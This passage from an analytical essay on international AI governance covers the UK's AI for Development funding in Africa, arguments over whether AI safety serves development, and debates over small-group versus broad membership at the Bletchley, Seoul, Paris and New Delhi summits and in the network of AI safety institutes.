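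The British contribution has since grown, partly because the programme expanded into Asia. The best account of the spending is *AI for Development* (2025), an annual review by the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO). It puts the British budget at £53 million, within a £63.6 million joint programme with Canada that runs to March 2029. A British press release of February 2026 gives the UK contribution as £58 million, but the University of Cape Town gives that figure for the British and Canadian money combined. None of these figures includes everything the other donors promised in 2023.

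By April 2025, about 17 months after Bletchley, the UK had paid out £6.46 million, or 12% of its budget for the programme. The programme covered twelve new or expanded research laboratories in eleven African countries, and the UK supported ten of these laboratories. Two of the ten, in Nigeria and Ethiopia, did not yet exist. That left eight, the number the UK had promised at Bletchley. Of the three African countries at the summit, Kenya and Rwanda had their British-supported laboratories, but Nigeria did not.

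The laboratories and their partner organisations have had most success advising governments. FCDO counted eleven policies or regulations that drew on their evidence, and researchers with AI4D grants helped draft the national AI strategies of Kenya and Nigeria and the African Union's AI strategy. This influence is real, but informing a policy is less demanding than the original aim of helping ten countries create sound regulatory frameworks.

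The direct benefits were small at that stage. The programme's tools had reached 1,100 people, including young Kenyans who used a chatbot about HIV testing. It had supported 19 graduate students and produced six data sets, which had been downloaded 513 times in total. The main work on language data had not started. The review gave the programme an A+, but it was led by FCDO's own programme managers, and the grade measures progress against modest first-year targets.

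In February 2026, more than two years after Bletchley, the UK announced support for a hub for 40 African languages, a compute hub at the University of Cape Town and an Asian observatory on AI, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026).

The Cape Town project has a budget of 8.37 million Canadian dollars over three years, according to IDRC's *Africa Compute Initiative*. In March 2026 the university expected its GPU cluster to be running within 12 months, with about 100 users in the first year and 300 by the end of the third (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). Researchers with unreliable internet would be able to submit jobs and collect the results when they were back online. At a workshop in May, participants were still discussing what kind of cluster to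 build and how to share it fairly. *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (Thwani, 2026) described the workshop as an early milestone and not a formal launch.

So the programme has delivered laboratories and policy advice well ahead of language data and compute, the two things critics had said were missing. By 2026 it had supported local innovation in more than 35 countries, according to FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*. The same document announced a follow-on programme for research into weather prediction, crops and drugs.

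The remaining years look less secure. USAID, the United States aid agency and an original partner, put money into the compute work but has since left the funders' group. Britain is cutting its aid budget to 0.3% of national income, and FCDO accepts that the cut will "inevitably have negative impacts for many programme beneficiaries". Some African countries will lose up to 90% of their British aid compared with 2024-25, according to Bond's *FCDO annual report* (2026). The UK has not withdrawn its targets for laboratories and regulation. But Vota (2026), in *FCDO Promises to Halve the Digital Divide. Where Is the Money?*, found only one line for digital work in the published aid budgets, worth £70 million over three years, and could not tell whether it covered AI for Development.

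### Whether safety serves development

Some researchers reject the idea that countries must choose between safety and development. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that countries with few resources suffer most when technology fails, so lasting development requires safety. A government that imports an AI system usually cannot retrain it and relies on others to have tested it properly.

They cite a 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. Frontier models could make such attacks more frequent. They also cite an estimate that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion", but these figures cannot both be right. Africa's GDP was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be at most about 0.2% of it.

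Wiaterek and colleagues take their other examples from two of the Bletchley signatories. In Kenya, people trusted M-PESA, a mobile payment service, because it had strong security and institutional backing, and it later transformed the economy. In the Philippines, the Bataan nuclear plant cost more than $2 billion and never operated, which they blame on planning that ignored local risks. Both cases support making a technology safe for the place where people will use it more than they support the Bletchley agenda, which emphasized what the most capable models might do anywhere. The researchers also define safety more broadly than the summit hosts did, to include bias and lost jobs.

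The two agendas overlap most clearly on cybersecurity. It was a main subject of the first round table at Bletchley, and a country with weak defences has an interest in whether the next model makes hacking easier. A month after the summit, *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) warned against uncritically accepting that highly capable AI would be good for development. It argued that decision-makers in the Global South needed to understand the dangers of such AI, including the risk that a system's goals differ from its makers'.

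Some of the critics also want more work on safety. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) complain that a technical focus could lead governments to overlook social and economic harm, but they also found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute and an early warning system with tests in at least 25 African languages. Their co-authors include Wiaterek, Adan and Jonathan Shock, who leads the Cape Town compute project.

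The UK has moved some way towards this view. In October 2025 the UK government (2025) announced an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, which will train students and policymakers and develop tools to detect risks in several African languages. AI for Development funds the hub.

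## Whether a small group should lead on frontier AI

At Bletchley and again at Seoul, ten wealthy countries and the EU took on most of the work of testing the most advanced AI models. A country outside this group can have no say in how governments test these models, even if it trains its own safety researchers. Supporters argue that only a small group can move quickly and protect sensitive information. Critics reply that frontier AI will affect the whole world, and that most countries have little reason to follow rules they did not help to write.

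### The case for a small core

Very few companies can build frontier models, and few governments have legal power over those companies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that international governance can therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide, and advanced chips from a supply chain in which many steps have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the argument would be much weaker if developers found much more efficient ways to train powerful models, or could spread training over many sites.

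Some test results are also dangerous to share. A published method for getting past a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Canada's AI safety institute generally favours openness about testing but would withhold such details, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by AISI, the British institute launched at Bletchley and now called the AI Security Institute. The law may also prevent institutes from sharing sensitive information about models even with each other, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

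The other argument for a small group is speed. CSIS wanted the institutes' international network to be open to more countries, but warned that members without technical expertise would make cooperation more expensive and could reduce its impact. It suggested requiring applicants to show a minimum level of skill and giving a greater say to members who contribute more, which would put the United States and the UK in the lead.

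Agreements made by a small group can also spread to more countries later. Adan's post *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, which appeared shortly before Bletchley, argues for wider membership but acknowledges this with the example of the global minimum tax. Governments first discussed the tax in the OECD and the G20, and it now involves more than 130 countries.

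These arguments do not fully explain who was in the group. Three of the sixteen companies that made safety commitments at Seoul are based in China or the United Arab Emirates, but neither country was among the ten. Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan and Singapore were included, though none of the sixteen companies is based in any of them. Political trust seems to explain the membership better than control over developers.

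### A proposal for two tracks

Shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, thirty researchers proposed making the division between a small group and a large one permanent. They suggested two tracks in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In Track 1, a core group of countries would negotiate the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. In Track 2, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and what it means for society. The researchers argue that small groups reach results more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions dealing with broader AI issues.

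The memo lists four possible criteria for Track 1: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of the most advanced systems, a concentration of expert talent, and established or developing regulation. It joins them with "and/or", so a country would not need to meet all four. The table applies the criteria to three of the Bletchley signatories, using information mainly from Okolo and Raji.

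| Criterion | India | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and talent | Significant capabilities; Bangalore an emerging AI hub | São Paulo an emerging AI hub | No city on the same list of hubs |
| Jurisdiction over leading developers | None of the sixteen Seoul companies | None of the sixteen | None of the sixteen |
| Regulation | Digital India Act proposed | AI bill with risk categories and penalties | AI and robotics bill with licensing rules |
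| On the memo's possible Track 1 list | Yes | No | No |

The memo's list consists of the EU and the ten countries from Seoul, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. It includes no African or Latin American countries.

India's capabilities easily justify its place. Brazil's absence is harder to explain, because developing regulation is one of the criteria and Brazil's bill would require a risk assessment before an AI system goes on the market. Spain and the Netherlands are on the list although neither has one of the sixteen companies, and the EU, which makes their AI law, is listed separately. Kenya's case is weaker on capability, but its bill could also count as developing regulation. The criteria are so loose that whoever applies them has a lot of discretion. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on fair criteria would be difficult, and they want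 a periodic review.

Track 1 countries would form the steering committee, set the agenda on advanced AI, and choose the hosts of future summits from among themselves. India could still have hosted in 2026, but Kenya could not host until it was admitted to Track 1. The memo also recommends that hosting rotate between regions where feasible, which would be difficult with no African or Latin American members in Track 1.

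The bigger problem is that the memo would assign cross-border risks to Track 1 but put most of the countries exposed to them in Track 2, which would discuss opportunities and social effects. The memo says the summits should actively seek the Global South's views and meet its needs, but does not say how.

### The case for wider membership

Participation in AI governance was already very uneven before anyone proposed two tracks. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN count of membership in the seven most important international AI initiatives. The seven G7 states belonged to all of them, and about a hundred states belonged to none.

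Adan argues on moral grounds that the people affected by AI should have a say in the rules, because a model released in one country can spread misinformation or put people out of work in another. Some proposed rules would also bind outsiders directly. Belfield suggests that only states with certified regulation of frontier AI should be able to import the most advanced chips. A government that had no part in setting the standard would have to meet it or do without the chips. The agency Belfield proposes would, however, also promote access to AI and share its benefits.

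Adan argues on practical grounds that capabilities spread as technology gets cheaper. AI tools for biological design already need relatively little compute, and a single country that failed to stop the publication of a dangerous tool could put everyone at risk. She concludes that exclusive arrangements will probably fail unless they eventually expand. She also thinks adding members later is risky, because early agreements can lock in terms that newcomers will not accept.

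Her two precedents are the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which she thinks faltered because the rich countries leading them left others out. They are weaker evidence than they look, because opposition within rich countries was a large part of why they failed. France abandoned the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

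Adan also predicted that excluded countries would turn to rival coalitions, and pointed to a new BRICS study group on AI. The BRICS leaders issued their own declaration on AI in 2025. But Brazil, India and Indonesia continued to attend the summits, so for now they are using BRICS in addition to the summits.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, which Adan co-wrote, describes ways in which Global South governments could affect catastrophic risk. Developers might train models in data centres in these countries, or depend on workers there for human feedback, the ratings used to teach a model which answers people prefer. Local firms could modify powerful open models. A few countries might themselves build the supercomputers needed to train models. India had built 18 supercomputers by 2023, four of them among the world's 500 fastest.

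The supercomputer route now looks the least likely. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of top-end chips, far beyond anything in the seven countries. The point about open models is stronger, because modifying a model takes much less compute than training one.

The same paper points out that, in past negotiations, developing countries changed the global debate on medicine patents by arguing that public health came first, and the debate on climate change by arguing that cutting emissions would slow their growth. They could resist limits on highly capable AI in the same way if they came to see the technology as essential for development. That is a good reason to involve them early, though it also supports the worry that a wider group would agree to less.

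Okolo and Raji want countries to help write agreements from the start, and object to their attending on the sidelines or signing texts "after they have been drafted". The Seoul Ministerial Statement may not meet this standard. Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria agreed to it but do not appear on the lists of participants, and it is unclear what part, if any, they had in writing it.

Governments that help draft an agreement do not always sign it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but none of the five had signed it by July 2025, according to Okolo and Raji.

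The two camps overlap. Adan is also one of the two-track memo's thirty authors, though the memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation. In her own post, she accepts that developed countries or great powers sometimes need to talk among themselves.

### The network of AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched a network of AI safety institutes, with the annex to the Seoul Declaration as its founding text. In September, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the network's members. Kenya was included, although it had not agreed to the annex. CSIS noted that Germany and Italy had agreed to it but were left out, though the EU's AI Office is a member.

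The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States as members. Kenya had not said whether it would set up an institute, so the network did not apply a strict test of capability, at least to its first members. CSIS proposed that countries like Kenya and Australia handle specialised tasks while the more mature institutes took on greater responsibility.

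India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025 but was not among the network's members in mid-2026. It is unclear whether it asked to join. The two-track memo would therefore put India in the inner group and Kenya outside it, whereas the network includes Kenya but not India.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February 2026 that it was unacceptable for Kenya to be the only Global South member, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). (*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* also counts Singapore as part of the Global South, which would make two members.) Thigo said researchers in Global South countries often have to evaluate models from the outside and lack the compute to do it properly.

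In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's membership has not changed since its launch.

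In mid-2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guide, written for outside organisations that test models. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guide is useful, but two years after the Seoul summit it is a modest result for a group promoted mainly for its speed. It is also public, so secrecy does not justify excluding other countries from writing it.

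### Paris and New Delhi

The hosts of the next two summits tried wider membership. In Paris, 61 countries endorsed the final declaration, whose aims included making AI more accessible to reduce digital divides, but the United States and the UK refused to sign. Paris produced fewer concrete results than the earlier summits, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty*, although it did produce a $400 million investment in public-interest AI and a coalition on AI's environmental impact, which India and Kenya joined.

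India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, reports that 88 countries endorsed the declaration. New Kerala (2026), an Indian news site, says the 88 include international organisations and that three more countries joined within days. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, puts the total at 92 countries as of March. On any of these counts, the declaration had the most endorsements of any in the series, and this time both the United States and the UK endorsed it.

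The summit produced many documents on access but few obligations. The declaration takes note of three voluntary initiatives: a charter on affordable access to basic AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one country to another, and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Research ICT Africa calls the governance commitments "operationally thin" and complains that the declaration does not explain how countries would overcome their lack of compute or capital. The UN secretary-general used the summit to call for a $3 billion fund for skills, data and affordable compute in developing countries, but this was not a pledge of money.

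Some smaller agreements were more specific. India, Kenya and Italy agreed to develop voice-based AI for farming, health, education and public services in Africa, designed for local languages and poor connections, according to The Economic Times' *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa* (2026). Frontier AI companies promised to share insights from data on how people use their models and to improve testing across languages and cultures. The testing promise addresses a long-standing complaint, since developers still test most models mainly in English. The companies are to report progress through an existing voluntary scheme.

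American officials also promoted a programme to help other countries build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models, as Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes. A country could get capable technology quickly this way, but it would still depend on foreign suppliers.

Safety became one of seven themes. The declaration describes secure and trustworthy AI as a foundation for trust and economic benefit, and Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report. But the South Centre's list of outcomes does not include the shared risk thresholds that ministers had planned at Seoul. Brookings described the event as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

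Members of the inner group were already moving away from safety a year before India's summit, so the new participants were not solely responsible for the shift. France had broadened the agenda in Paris, where the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety".

### Who was still missing in New Delhi

The South Centre thought the New Delhi summit showed that a summit can put developing countries' needs first. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) were less impressed. They accept that New Delhi was the first summit open to people without an invitation, and cite a figure of 600,000 participants, but they complain about who had influence once inside.

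Alanoca and Okolo report that the organisers left civil society out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. The only all-women panel, which included some of the companies' sharpest critics, got the last slot on the last day in a distant room. The dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. They also argue that companies could define terms such as "sovereignty" to suit themselves, and that a government gains little independence by building on systems it cannot audit.

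The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) describes a better experience, with a wider and more diverse range of participants. The group helped bring nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to Delhi, but they spoke at two days of events that the group had organised with an Indian partner. This fits Alanoca and Okolo's observation that critics mostly met outside the main programme.

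Alanoca and Okolo also regret the move away from safety and governance. They want the summits to include more people and deal with AI's harms. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027, where they expect visas and high prices to keep people out.

On the final day of the New Delhi summit, research groups from India, Brazil and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a result that did not depend on governments. The network plans five projects in its first year: tests of models in many languages, a classification of gender-related harms, advice on government purchasing, better evaluation methods, and an assessment of AI tools for health workers. Its founders hope to supply evidence from countries that are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, which is a founding partner, warned that several such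 networks were starting at once and needed to coordinate.

### Capability, exposure and the cost of breadth

Defenders and critics of a small leading group disagree about what should give a government influence over the rules for frontier AI, though hardly anyone wants to keep the Global South out of the summits altogether. Defenders think influence should depend mostly on the ability to act, since a government that cannot test a model or restrain its developer has little to offer in a negotiation on how to do so. Critics think exposure to harm should count as well. Thigo argued in New Delhi that the countries most harmed by AI should help decide which risks to measure.

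Exposure can also give people expertise. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi in the same session, which Digital Watch transcribed. A pregnant woman who tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken needs to get to a clinic, but her words in the local language literally mean that she has thrown away water. A model tested mainly in English could miss the emergency, and an institute in London or San Francisco is unlikely to think of testing for it.

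Neither capability nor exposure works well as the only test for membership. Thigo joked that the global north of AI is "two countries and a few companies", and a strict test of capability would exclude most of the ten Seoul countries. A strict test of exposure would admit every country, which the UN already does through its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all 193 member states. The UN also has a scientific panel that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

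It would be more sensible to divide the work by task. Governments with the necessary skills and legal powers could run the sensitive tests, while a wider group helped decide which harms to test for and how much risk is tolerable. CSIS, which supports opening the institutes' network to more countries if they have enough expertise, expects that developing countries could spot risks the current members have missed. The two-track proposal does not allow for this division because it assigns all cross-border risk to Track 1.

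The record is mixed on whether including more countries makes agreements less substantive. At Bletchley the small group produced a more practical document than the wider group did, but at Seoul the wider group of ministers planned shared risk thresholds. New Delhi had the most signatories and some of the weakest commitments, but the hosts, the agenda and the American government had all changed by then, so it is hard to isolate the effect of group size. The United States rejected a text with 61 signatories in Paris and accepted one with about 90 in New Delhi, which suggests that the content mattered more to it than the size of the group.
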